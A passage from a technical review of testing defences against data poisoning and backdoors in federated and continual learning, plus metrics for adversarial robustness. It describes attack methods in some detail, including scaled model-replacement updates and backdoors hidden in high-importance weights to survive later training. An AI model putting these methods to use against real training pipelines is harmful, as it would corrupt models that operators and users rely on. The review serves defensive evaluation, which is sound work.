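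Like the trimmed mean, FedRecover did best on easier datasets. On MNIST, the attack lowered accuracy from 92% to 80%, and FedRecover restored it to 91%. On FashionMNIST, the attack lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 64%, and FedRecover raised it to 72.7%. But FedRecover finished 11 percentage points below the original accuracy on FEMNIST and 19 below it on CIFAR-10.

Khan and colleagues also compared FedRecover with discarding the model and retraining from scratch with only the honest clients. In one test, FedRecover reached about 76% using exact client updates in a fifth of the rounds. Retraining for the same number of exact rounds reached about 80%, and it didn't need FedRecover's stored history, which took about 200 GB in a 1,000-round MNIST experiment. Papers on recovery methods should include this comparison.

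FedRecover also depends on correct detection. When the detector missed 30% of attackers and wrongly removed 30% of honest clients, the recovered model scored 67% on FEMNIST, compared with 66% for the damaged model. A longer initial phase of exact updates raised the result to 70%, still below the 82% reached without an attack. Tests that assume perfect detection therefore leave out part of the defence.

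FLDetector and FedRecover both need a history of each client's updates. A phone that takes part once or twice can't supply one, so Khan and colleagues consider both defences unsuitable for cross-device learning.

### The plain mean on a large text task

To test at cross-device scale, Khan and colleagues used StackOverflow, a collection of posts from 342,477 users of a programming website. Each user was a client, and training ran for 1,500 rounds with 50 clients per round. The server averaged the updates and used no added defence.

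Stat-Opt did substantial damage when 20% of clients were malicious, but Khan and colleagues consider it impractical for an attacker to control the roughly 60,000 devices this would require. They report that the plain mean was unaffected when fewer than 5% of clients were malicious, and they measured no loss below 2%. At 2%, an average round includes one attacker. An earlier study of FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and a shopping dataset found some damage even when only 0.01% of clients were malicious, so the StackOverflow result may not apply to other tasks.

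Khan and colleagues conclude that the plain mean is robust at this scale, but their evidence covers only one attack, Stat-Opt, which was designed to get past robust rules. Because a plain mean places no limit on what a client can send, a single attacker can cancel the effect of averaging by multiplying its update by the number of clients in the round. The server also used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each weight's step to the size of recent updates, which may have limited the damage from any one round. Before relying on the plain mean, an operator should repeat the test with much larger malicious updates and the server settings planned for deployment.

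### A benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 poisoning attacks and 17 defences under the same conditions. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, FedSGD and a version of federated averaging, and IID and non-IID data, which gives 2,040 combinations of attack, defence and setting. All clients took part in every round, so the benchmark doesn't cover the cross-device setting.

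The table gives the global model's accuracy in percent under some of the untargeted attacks, averaged over the defences, training algorithms and data splits. Sign flipping reverses the sign of the update the attacker would have sent if honest. ALIE makes small changes that stay within the normal spread of honest updates. MinMax makes the largest change that leaves the malicious update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The Fang attack is the version designed to get past Krum, a rule that selects the update closest to its neighbours.

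| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 71.2 |
| Random noise | 66.5 | 50.3 |
| Sign flipping | 57.9 | 54.2 |
| ALIE | 57.6 | 70.1 |
| MinMax | 60.3 | 65.7 |
| Fang | 60.9 | 50.5 |

Averaged across all 17 rules, random noise did as much damage on CIFAR-10 as the Fang attack and far more than ALIE or MinMax. This doesn't necessarily contradict Khan and colleagues' advice to avoid simple attacks, because an average doesn't show how much damage an attack does to its intended target. An attack designed for one rule may do little against the other 16. Suppose it lowers accuracy by 60 points against its intended target and by 5 points against each of the others. Its average effect is only 8 points, less than that of a crude attack that lowers accuracy by 20 points against every rule, even though an operator who uses the targeted rule could lose 60 points.

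Zhang and colleagues show that tests should include simple attacks, since some elaborate defences fail against them. A defence's score should be its lowest accuracy under any of the attacks, not its average, and at least one attack should be tailored to the defence.

The benchmark also casts some doubt on the claim that MNIST is inherently robust, because the attacks in the table lowered accuracy more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Most of this difference came from the non-IID runs. With FedSGD, accuracy under the MinMax attack averaged 87.2% on IID MNIST but only 27.6% on non-IID MNIST. MNIST can therefore be a hard test when the clients' data are skewed enough, although the network and the number of attackers could also explain why these results differ from Khan and colleagues'.

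In BadNets, one of the backdoor attacks, malicious clients added a trigger to 20 of the 64 images in each training batch and changed those images' labels. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images averaged 69.7%, 1.5 points below normal, but the backdoor worked on 74.2% of the triggered images.

The best defence also depended on the goal of the attack. FLTrust, which gives more weight to updates that agree with one the server computes from its own clean data, had the highest average accuracy under untargeted attacks, 92.0% on MNIST and 72.0% on CIFAR-10. But on CIFAR-10, targeted attacks, most of them backdoors, succeeded against it 46.3% of the time. They succeeded only 8.6% of the time against Multi-Krum, which averages several updates that lie close to their neighbours, but its accuracy under untargeted attacks was only 64.6%.

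Zhang and colleagues combine accuracy and backdoor resistance in a single score:

$$\text{TDR} = \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}} + 1 - \text{attack success rate}$$

If a defence's score is the fraction of accuracy the model keeps plus the fraction of backdoor attempts that fail, a perfect defence scores 2. A score of 1.6 could mean that the model keeps all its accuracy and the backdoor works 40% of the time, or that the backdoor never works and the model loses 40% of its accuracy. These outcomes are very different for an operator, so evaluations should report the two fractions separately.

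### Clients that undo adversarial training

Separate poisoning and evasion tests can both miss the same attack. *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies malicious clients that remove the robustness gained from adversarial training while leaving clean accuracy high. A poisoning test that measures only clean accuracy would miss this damage, as would an evasion test on a model trained by only honest clients.

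The simplest version of the attack replaces the global model in a single round. Let $G$ be the current global weights, $R$ the weights that the attacker wants, and $1/\gamma$ the attacker's share of the average. The attacker sends

$$U = G + \gamma (R - G)$$

Suppose 40 clients have equal shares in the average, one weight is currently 0.5, and the attacker wants it to be 0.3. The attacker sends 0.5 + 40 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −7.5. Near the end of training, the other 39 clients will send values close to 0.5, so the average will be about (39 × 0.5 − 7.5) / 40 = 0.3.

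In the first experiment, one attacker used this method to insert a model trained without adversarial examples. The robust figures come from ten steps of PGD, and all figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Clean, no attacker | Robust, no attacker | Clean, after attack | Robust, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.5 | 42.7 | 85.0 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.5 | 10.6 | 38.9 | 0.4 |
| CelebA | 80.9 | 51.6 | 82.2 | 0.1 |
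| Fake news | 72.8 | 38.0 | 78.6 | 5.6 |

Clean accuracy rose on three of the four datasets because the attack also removed the drop in clean accuracy that adversarial training usually causes. An attack stronger than PGD could lower the higher robust accuracies, so they are less certain than the near-zero ones.

A real attacker wouldn't normally have a non-robust model to insert, so Kim and colleagues let a few colluding clients make one from the global model. On CIFAR-10, the clients trained it on their own images, half of which they had altered with PGD and labelled with the wrong class the model assigned to them. After five rounds, the clients switched to unaltered images to restore clean accuracy. The model lost its robustness within a few rounds, even with only one to five attackers, although smaller groups produced models with lower clean accuracy because they had less data.

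The trimmed mean stopped the single-round attack. The server discards a value such as −7.5 because it lies far outside the honest updates, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 42.3%. Taking the median of each weight worked about as well, at 41.6%. A tester who tested only this attack would conclude that either rule was a good defence.

The attackers can also move the model gradually. In the repeated version, they multiply the change by a factor between 0 and 1 and send it every round, so their updates stay closer to the honest ones. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 rounds of this attack, with 40 clients in total. The last column shows results for a hybrid defence that Kim and colleagues propose.

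| Attackers | Values trimmed at each end | Trimmed mean, % | Hybrid defence, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.1 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 12.0 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.0 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 8 | 12.1 | 23.7 |

Clean accuracy stayed between 78% and 83% in all these tests. Flipped labels and random noise reduced robust accuracy much less when the server used a trimmed mean, which again shows the value of testing with an attack designed around the defence.

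In every row, however, the attackers outnumber the values trimmed at each end, so some malicious values can survive even if all the attackers push in the same direction. These results show what happens when an operator underestimates the number of attackers, not whether the attack defeats a trimmed mean with the right setting. A CIFAR-100 experiment with 50 clients, 10 attackers and 10 values trimmed at each end comes closer to testing that, and smaller steps let the attackers partly evade the defence.

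The median largely held up unless more than half the clients were malicious, but it can weaken adversarial training. Kim and colleagues also tested a federation in which only 15 of the 40 clients had the computing power to generate adversarial images. Robustness was 14% lower with the trimmed mean and 20% lower with the median than when the same amount of adversarial training was spread evenly across all clients. This is probably because both rules favour values near the middle, and most clients were no longer training for robustness. The run without attackers therefore needs a measure of robust accuracy as well as clean accuracy, and it should reproduce any differences in the clients' computing power.

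The hybrid defence uses the median for the five layers (of 21) in which robust and non-robust models differ most, and a trimmed mean for the other 16. It preserved more robustness than the trimmed mean alone, but robustness was still at most 23.7%, compared with 42.7% without an attack. Kim and colleagues tested it with the same attack they had used on the trimmed mean. Attackers who knew about the hybrid defence could try to concentrate their changes in the 16 layers that don't use the median, so these results are probably optimistic.

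## Testing continual training against poisoned data

A malicious federated client can keep sending harmful updates for as long as it takes part, but someone who poisons a continual learner may control the data for only one task. Training on later tasks can gradually undo the damage or preserve it, so the tester has to continue training after the attack and measure the model again after each later task.

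### Running the test

The threat model specifies the poisoned task, the share of corrupted examples and the attacker's goal. The tester then trains on the whole task sequence twice, once with the poison and once without, using the same task order and random seed. After the poisoned task and each later one, the tester records clean accuracy on every task so far. For a backdoor, the tester also records the attack success rate on triggered inputs, excluding those already in the attacker's chosen class.

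Poisoning each of five tasks in turn takes five poisoned runs and one clean run. Each poisoned run is identical to the clean run until its poisoned task, so the tester can save the clean model after each task and start each poisoned run from the clean model as it was just before the poisoned task. This reduces the total training across all six runs from 30 tasks to 20.

The table shows an imaginary learner with poison in the second of five tasks. All figures are percentages.

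| Measured after | Backdoor success | Task 1 accuracy, poisoned run | Task 1 accuracy, clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 2 | 95 | 55 | 75 |
| Task 3 | 70 | 45 | 60 |
| Task 4 | 30 | 36 | 45 |
| Task 5 | 8 | 30 | 32 |

If each task lasts a month, the backdoor worked on most triggered inputs for two months, and accuracy on task 1 was at first 20 points lower than the clean learner's. A tester who measured only after task 5 would find a backdoor that hardly works and a loss of two points on task 1. The poisoned learner never recovered, and the gap shrank because the clean learner forgot task 1 too.

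### Induced forgetting and false memories

Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, attacked the first of five tasks learned with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), without changing that task's training data. They added a small grey square to 1% of the training images in later tasks and gave those images a wrong label. The attacker had no access to the model and did not need to know about future tasks, but had to be able to poison at least one task after the target.

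They used Split MNIST and permuted MNIST, in which every task has all ten digits but shuffles the pixels differently. They reported accuracy on the first task when 10%, 25% or 50% of its test images carried the square. Combining triggered and clean images in one figure obscures how well the trigger works, but the accuracy on triggered images alone can be calculated. If accuracy is 68.64% on a whole test set and 97.97% on its untouched half, it must be 39.31% on the triggered half. The table gives these calculated accuracies in percent.

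| Poisoned tasks | Permuted MNIST, clean | Permuted MNIST, triggered | Split MNIST, clean | Split MNIST, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 98.0 | 39.3 | 98.6 | 53.6 |
| 4 and 5 | 98.0 | 82.8 | 98.3 | 53.7 |
| 5 only | 98.1 | 84.7 | 96.4 | 53.9 |

Umer and colleagues describe the result as forgetting, but the model still recognised at least 96% of the first task's ordinary images. It had learned an association with the square that overrode what it had learned about the digits, and they also call this a false memory. On Split MNIST, poisoning one task worked as well as poisoning four. A model that always gives the same answer when choosing between two digits is right about half the time, so the square seems to have determined most answers. On permuted MNIST, poisoning a single task had much less effect.

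Umer and colleagues also claim that the model won't forget the misinformation over time. Their experiments can't show this, because the last task was always poisoned, so no clean training followed. *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (Umer and Polikar, 2022) extended the attack to a trigger that people can't see and to learners that rehearse on generated examples. Poisoning as little as 1% of one task's data was again enough for the attack to work.

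### One poisoned task and no stored examples

*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker with even less information. This attacker supplies the images for one task and knows nothing about the model, the earlier tasks or the future ones. The attacker keeps the labels correct and only degrades the images, for instance by blurring them. Degrading half of the classes lets the network tell the classes apart by their blur instead of learning what the objects look like.

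The table shows final accuracy (%) on Split CIFAR-10 with poison in the third of five tasks. Learning without forgetting (LwF) stores no past examples and relies on distillation using only the new images. Joint training uses all five tasks at once, including the poisoned images.

| Training | Degraded images | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | None | 93.4 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
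| Joint | Both classes | 94.1 | 0.1 | 93.1 | 74.9 |
| Joint | One class (bait) | 93.8 | 46.2 | 92.7 | 83.8 |
| LwF | None | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.9 | 60.5 |
| LwF | Both classes | 59.1 | 39.9 | 65.4 | 57.8 |
| LwF | One class (bait) | 43.8 | 41.9 | 50.2 | 46.0 |

In joint training, the damage was limited to the poisoned task. With LwF, the bait also lowered accuracy by 18.5 points on earlier tasks and 13.7 points on later ones. Pawlak and colleagues conclude that poisoning has more severe consequences in continual learning, but this depends on the attack. The bait lowered overall accuracy by 9.3 points in joint training and 14.5 points with LwF, while degrading both classes lowered it by 18.2 points in joint training and only 2.7 points with LwF.

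Their CIFAR-100 results show that measuring accuracy only at the end of the task sequence can miss the damage. Immediately after the poisoned task, one attack had reduced an EWC learner's accuracy on earlier tasks from 27.8% to 15.2%. By the end of the sequence, the clean learner had fallen to 17.8% on those tasks, and the published averages imply that every attacked learner finished within about 1.5 points of that score. Measuring accuracy only on the poisoned task can be just as misleading. On Split CIFAR-10, the bait raised an EWC learner's accuracy on the poisoned task from 34.3% to 40.6%, while its accuracy on earlier tasks fell from 22.2% to 6.3%.

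An operator may not notice the attack during training. Validation images usually come from the same supplier as the training images, so they carry the same blur. Pawlak and colleagues found that validation accuracy looked reasonable while accuracy on clean test images was much lower. The tester therefore needs clean test images from a separate source.

The attack requires a large share of poisoned data. Degrading 80% of the images in the affected classes did much less harm than degrading all of them. A replay buffer also counters the attack, since clean examples from earlier tasks make training more like joint training. That protection depends on the buffer being clean, which Pawlak and colleagues consider unrealistic. A test of a replay learner should therefore include a run with some poisoned examples already in the buffer.

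### Backdoors that survive later tasks

Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, planted three existing backdoors in the first task of Split CIFAR-10 and found that they weakened as training continued. With LwF, the backdoors' success rates averaged 73% to 75% over the five tasks. These averages don't show the decline. For example, a backdoor with rates of 100%, 95%, 80%, 60% and 40% would have the same average as one that stayed at 75%.

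They then designed two backdoors to persist as the model learned new tasks. In the blind task backdoor, the attacker alters the loss calculation code that the victim runs for every task. The attacker never sees the training data and doesn't need to predict future tasks, because the code poisons each one as it arrives. In the latent task backdoor, the attacker controls the training of one task and has no influence over the others.

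The latent backdoor takes advantage of the way continual learners protect old knowledge. EWC, for example, adds a penalty to the loss on a new task:

$$\ell_{\text{total}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \lambda \sum_i I_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ after the previous task, $I_i$ measures how much that weight mattered, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 2.5 to the penalty if its importance is 10, but 0.025 if its importance is 0.1. If an attacker stores the backdoor in important weights, the penalty therefore discourages later training from changing them. Guo and colleagues estimate each weight's importance from the one task they control, take roughly the top 2%, and embed the trigger in most of those.

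This is the opposite of the federated case described by Vassilev and colleagues, where backdoors lasted longer in the parameters the model used least. Honest federated clients keep overwriting frequently used parameters, whereas a continual learner is designed to preserve those that mattered for old tasks.

With ResNet-18, the latent backdoor succeeded about 90% of the time on average against both learners that penalise changes and learners that use replay. Clean accuracy fell by about four points. On a text task with ten stages, success averaged 93.4% and was lowest, at 85%, after the last stage. When Guo and colleagues started the attack at different tasks, its success rate fell by less than two points with each later task.

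Those sequences had at most ten tasks. *BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors over 20 to 35 tasks on graph models, which classify items such as research papers using the links between them. The trigger is a small group of extra nodes attached to the item. The attacker has full access to the model and its training during the first task, but knows nothing about the data or classes in future tasks. BadGCL chooses a trigger that, during training, changes the model's weights in much the same direction as the clean task does, so that later efforts to preserve the first task also preserve the backdoor.

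The table shows results in percent after 35 tasks on CoraFull, a citation network, for one replay-based learner.

| Attack on the first task | Clean, task-incremental | Success, task-incremental | Clean, class-incremental | Success, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.76 | – | 78.12 | – |
| Simple subgraph trigger | 72.46 | 55.38 | 13.83 | 3.12 |
| Latent task backdoor | 81.64 | 83.15 | 39.26 | 2.98 |
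| BadGCL | 92.54 | 99.46 | 77.93 | 98.74 |

The latent backdoor worked well when the model was given each item's task, but it almost never worked when the model had to choose among all 70 classes. A persistence result from one setting may therefore not hold in the other.

BadGCL's own results are strong, but the comparison with rival attacks needs checking. With the simple trigger, average accuracy over 35 tasks fell from 78% to 14%, which poisoning a small part of one task shouldn't cause. Those learners had forgotten most of what they learned, so the trigger's 3% success rate may partly reflect a forgotten target class, as with the SAE attack. The tester can check this with ordinary items from that class.

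Li and colleagues also replaced the 5th, 10th or 15th task in a sequence with the first one, and the backdoor's success rate rose each time. They interpret this as benign retraining reviving the backdoor, but they also describe the repeated task as poisoned. If it still included the triggered examples, the model was simply poisoned a second time. Repeating the task with only its clean examples would show whether benign retraining is enough to revive the backdoor.

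Li and colleagues tried five defences against BadGCL. The most effective reduced its class-incremental success rate only from 98.74% to 89.42%, and it lowered clean accuracy by nine points.

### Removing poisoned examples

A defence can also try to remove the poison before the model learns from it. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, assume that an attacker may poison a small share of every task. Such an attacker doesn't need to know about future tasks, because they can poison each one in turn. Their model keeps a pretrained image network fixed and adds a small module, called an expert, for each task. Freezing the old experts prevents forgetting, but it would also preserve any backdoor they had learned.

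The defence works in three steps:

1. It divides the images of each class into two groups by their features and marks the more tightly clustered group as suspicious, since a shared trigger tends to make images look alike to the network.
2. It trains the new expert on the remaining images, gives the suspicious ones new labels, and brings back those whose gradients agree with the rest of their new class.
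3. At test time, it sends each image to the expert whose classes it most resembles.

The defence's first step can discard clean data. Suppose a class has 400 varied photographs of cars and 100 from one fixed roadside camera. The camera's pictures probably form the tighter group, so the defence would mark them as suspicious even without an attack. A test should report how many images the defence removes from unpoisoned data, and how many of those it later recovers.

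Lin and colleagues report that their method outperforms strong continual-learning baselines, although each result comes from a single training run. Their proof that the first step works assumes that clean and poisoned images form well-separated groups. An attacker who knows about the defence could vary the trigger to spread the poisoned images out, so the evaluation should include this kind of adaptive attack.

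Their baseline results also show that the most persistent attack isn't always the most dangerous. On Split CIFAR-10, a simple backdoor called BadNets succeeded more often than the latent task backdoor against all four replay methods, with success rates of 13% to 52% compared with 9% to 25%. An attacker who can poison every task can probably renew a simple backdoor before it fades, which would explain the difference. Lin and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with Guo and colleagues', but they apply to attackers with different access.

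### Federated models that never stop training

Malicious clients can also renew a backdoor in a long-running federated model. In *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) trained a model on handwritten characters for 12,000 rounds with 3% of clients malicious. Under every existing defence they tested, the backdoor's success rate eventually approached 100%, an effect they call backdoor leakage.

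No filter catches every malicious update, and the ones it misses accumulate over a long training run. A short test could therefore make a leaky defence look almost perfect. Suppose 50 clients take part in each round, 3% of them are malicious, and a defence removes 95% of the malicious updates. An average of 0.075 malicious updates get through per round, which adds up to 7.5 over 100 rounds and 900 over 12,000.

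Stopping training early can help keep a model from learning a backdoor. With 3% malicious clients, the model reached 99% accuracy on its main task while the backdoor still worked no more than 1% of the time. With 25% malicious clients, however, the model learned the backdoor before the main task. A model that stops training also can't adapt to changes in the clients' data.

Wang and colleagues train two models. The backbone model learns from every client without any defence, so it keeps up with changes but also acquires the backdoor. The shadow model learns only from clients that pass a filter, and its training stops early. If the backbone assigns an input to the attacker's target class, the shadow model makes the final decision. When the backbone's accuracy on that class changes sharply, the server treats this as a sign of data drift and trains a new shadow model from scratch.

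With 35% of clients malicious, the attack succeeded 3.1% of the time against this system and 100% of the time against every other defence compared. The attackers don't have to predict future data because they remain in the federation and can change their poison as the data change. But they otherwise follow the training program, so the result doesn't cover clients that send arbitrary updates. The main version of the defence also requires the operator to know which class the attacker is targeting. A tester should do at least one run without that knowledge, and should measure accuracy on the target class just before each retraining, when the shadow model is most out of date.

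In *SacFL* (Zhong, Bao and colleagues, 2025), the clients detect drift themselves. Each client compares the output of its model's early layers before and after a short period of local training. A large change means a new task has begun. The system then uses saved final layers from old tasks, and public data that stand in for those tasks, to judge whether the new task is adversarial. If it is, the server switches to the Krum aggregation rule until the next task arrives. The attack is in the current task's data and requires no knowledge of later tasks.

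A test of such a detector needs many honest tasks as well as an adversarial one. With only two honest tasks, a detector that wrongly flags 20% of them on average would still have a 64% chance of raising no false alarm. False alarms matter because they could lead Krum to exclude the few clients that have begun to see new but honest data.

### Honest drift and the control run

Drift and poisoning are hard to tell apart because both change the training data, move the model's weights and reduce accuracy on old tasks. Sometimes they even produce identical data, as when an attacker blurs every picture in a task but keeps the correct labels, and an honest supplier has a dirty lens. The model should learn from the blurred pictures if its later inputs will also be blurred, but the attacker's pictures do harm because the later inputs are sharp.

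Pawlak and colleagues' own detector measures how much a new task changes the network's internal responses and raises an alarm if the change exceeds a threshold set on a clean task. In their test, 8% of tasks were poisoned. The detector classified 92.3% of tasks correctly when the attacker had degraded every class, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 92%. These figures imply that, out of 1,000 tasks, it would catch 64 of the 80 poisoned ones and wrongly flag about 61 honest ones. Against the bait attack, it would catch 48 and wrongly flag about 106.

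To separate the effects of drift and attack, the tester needs a control run with drift but no poisoned data. It should use the same clients, task order and amount of new data as the attacked run. The table shows hypothetical final accuracies, in percent, for all four runs.

| Data | No poison | Poison |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 80 | 77 |
| Drifting | 72 | 66 |

The attack lowers accuracy by three points on stable data and six on drifting data. Drift alone lowers it by eight points, so a tester who compared the attacked run on drifting data with the clean run on stable data would wrongly attribute the full 14-point drop to the attack.

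The same runs can test a detector. Any alarm in the drifting run without poison is a false alarm. The drift in that run should change the model about as much as the attack does, since otherwise a detector could pass by flagging any large change. For the marketplace's image classifier, a suitable control might be a month in which sellers switch to a new phone camera, with correct labels and no triggers. The testers would then start the marketplace's two-copy backdoor test from that month and count the alarms in each copy.

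## Reporting clean and adversarial accuracy together

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy can rank the same two models in opposite orders, so reporting only one can change which model looks better. Mi and colleagues tested class-incremental learners with 200 stored examples on Split CIFAR-10. With SCORE, a variant of adversarial training, the learner classified 48.65% of unaltered images correctly but only 0.93% under AutoAttack. With ordinary adversarial training, the figures were 28.18% and 16.94%.

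The better choice depends partly on how often attacks happen. If a share $q$ of the inputs is adversarial, overall accuracy is

$$A = (1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}} + q\,A_{\text{robust}}$$

Ordinary adversarial training is the better choice only when $q$ exceeds about 56%. If 1% of inputs are adversarial, it is better only when an error under attack is more than about 127 times as harmful as an ordinary error. One model is better than another for every operator only if its clean and adversarial accuracy are both at least as high.

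### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Every error under attack has one of two causes. Either the model misclassifies the unaltered image, or it classifies that image correctly and the attack changes the answer. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call these natural error and boundary error:

$$1 - A_{\text{robust}} = (1 - A_{\text{clean}}) + (A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{robust}})$$

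SCORE has a robust error of 99.07%, made up of 51.35 points of natural error and 47.72 points of boundary error. Ordinary adversarial training has a robust error of 83.06%, made up of 71.82 points of natural error and 11.24 points of boundary error, so most of its failures are on inputs it misclassifies even without an attack. This analysis led to the TRADES defence, whose training loss has one term for each kind of error and a parameter $\beta$ that sets the balance between them.

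Reducing either clean or adversarial error can increase the other. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for an artificial two-class problem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). One feature of each input points to the correct class 95% of the time, and the attacker can't change it enough to matter. Many other features are only weakly related to the class, but their average almost always points to the correct one. The attacker can make that average point to the wrong class by shifting each weak feature slightly.

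Suppose the reliable feature is correct for 950 of 1,000 inputs and misleading for the other 50. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most ten mistakes, so it must get at least 40 of the 50 right. This requires it to follow the weak features at least 80% of the time when they disagree with the reliable one. The attack makes the weak features wrong, so they now disagree with the reliable feature on the other 950 inputs. The classifier therefore gets at most 20% of those right, or 190 inputs. The 50 inputs with a misleading reliable feature don't raise this limit, because the classifier could get them right under attack only by making more mistakes on ordinary clean inputs. Its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

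If the reliable feature is right with probability $p$ and clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, robust accuracy is at most $p\delta/(1-p)$. When $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, while a classifier that uses only the reliable feature scores 95% on both measures. The second classifier's clean accuracy is four points lower, but its robust accuracy is at least 76 points higher.

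People seem to be a counterexample, since small changes to a picture rarely fool them. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people score lower than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle features that people ignore.

### Replies to the theory

One reply is that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from the classifier rather than the data. Nakkiran studied a problem in which every linear classifier faces a severe trade-off, and concluded that robustness is at odds with simplicity. On this view, a more complex model could be both accurate and robust.

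In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) support this view with a proof for two-class problems. They compare the best possible robust classifier with the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error. If the classifier can take any shape, the distance between the two decision boundaries is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, or to $\epsilon$ if the Bayes boundary is smooth enough.

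Morris and colleagues describe the earlier theorem as a result about linear classifiers, but it covers every classifier. The two results are still compatible. The new proof assumes that the data have continuous densities, whereas the reliable feature in the artificial problem takes only two values. The new proof also limits how far the boundary moves, not how many inputs it crosses. If 20% of the inputs lie between the two boundaries, clean accuracy can change by up to 20 points.

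The proof also covers training on a finite sample, but it requires more than $\epsilon^{-1.5d}$ examples, where $d$ is the number of values in an input. For CIFAR-10 images and a budget of $\epsilon = 8/255$, the required number of examples has over 6,900 digits. An operator therefore can't use the theorem to work out how much accuracy a real image classifier has to lose.

Unlimited data doesn't always remove the trade-off either. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for one simplified family of models with infinite data, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount in some problems and not at all in others.

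### How much of the cost is avoidable

When continual and federated learning models are trained adversarially, much of the drop in clean accuracy seems to come from the continual or federated training itself. When Mi and colleagues trained on all tasks at once, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 12.5 points. In their eight class-incremental comparisons with a replay buffer, the drop was between 17 and 36 points. The images were the same, so the extra loss must come from learning them in sequence.

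Better methods can recover some of this loss without giving up robustness. Adding Mi and colleagues' method to TRADES, with 200 stored examples, raised clean accuracy from 22.42% to 43.34% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 15.53% to 18.35%. In the 2023 federated study by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary training on non-IID CIFAR-10 reached 61.10% clean accuracy. Plain adversarial training lowered this by 46 points, while their defence, DBFAT, lowered it by nine and was more robust. A paper shouldn't describe a loss of clean accuracy as an unavoidable consequence of robustness when another method loses less and withstands the same attack better.

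Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could even raise clean accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly on MNIST. Clean accuracy fell in all of Mi and colleagues' replay experiments, however, even though a small replay buffer also leaves few images of earlier tasks to train on.

### Ratios and attack success rates

Some papers combine the two accuracies into a single number. The table shows three common measures computed from Mi and colleagues' class-incremental results on Split CIFAR-10. The last row shows the results for a classifier that gives every image the same label. All figures are percentages except the drop, which is in percentage points.

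| Training and stored examples | Clean | AutoAttack | Drop | Attack success rate | Robust ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCORE, 200 | 48.65 | 0.93 | 47.72 | 98.1 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary adversarial, 200 | 28.18 | 16.94 | 11.24 | 39.9 | 60.1 |
| TRADES, 200 | 22.42 | 15.53 | 6.89 | 30.7 | 69.3 |
| Ordinary adversarial, 5,120 | 61.88 | 26.69 | 35.19 | 56.9 | 43.1 |
| TRADES, 5,120 | 20.36 | 16.18 | 4.18 | 20.5 | 79.5 |
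| Always the same label | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

With 5,120 examples, ordinary adversarial training is 41.5 points more accurate than TRADES on clean images and 10.5 points more accurate under attack. But TRADES has a smaller drop in accuracy under attack, a lower attack success rate and a higher ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy. All three measures favour models with low clean accuracy, and a classifier that always outputs the same label gets a perfect score on each.

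Robust accuracy avoids this fault but can still mislead when clean accuracy is low. The constant classifier has learned nothing, yet it beats SCORE under attack, 10% to 0.93%. Reports therefore need to give both accuracies alongside the score of a constant classifier.

The ratio and the attack success rate add up to 100% only if images the model misclassifies when clean also count as errors under attack. Some programs don't count this way. On SVHN, one model that Hossain and colleagues tested scored slightly higher under PGD than on clean images, which gives a ratio of 101%. PGD must have turned some wrong answers into right ones. A worst-case measure should count those images as errors, because the attacker could have left them unchanged.

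"Attack success rate" also needs a definition wherever it appears. Xiong and colleagues write that federated-learning researchers usually measure it as the drop in accuracy. For SCORE in the table above, that definition gives 47.7% instead of 98.1%.

### The worst case for each input

Suppose a model classifies ten inputs correctly before any attack. Attack A fools it on inputs 1 to 4 and attack B on inputs 3 to 7. Accuracy is 60% under A and 50% under B, so the mean is 55%. But an attacker who can choose between A and B for each input can fool the model on inputs 1 to 7, which leaves an accuracy of 30%.

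For $K$ attacks, this worst-case measure is the union accuracy that Dai and colleagues used:

$$A_{\text{combined}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{k=1,\dots,K}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta_i^{(k)})=y_i\big]$$

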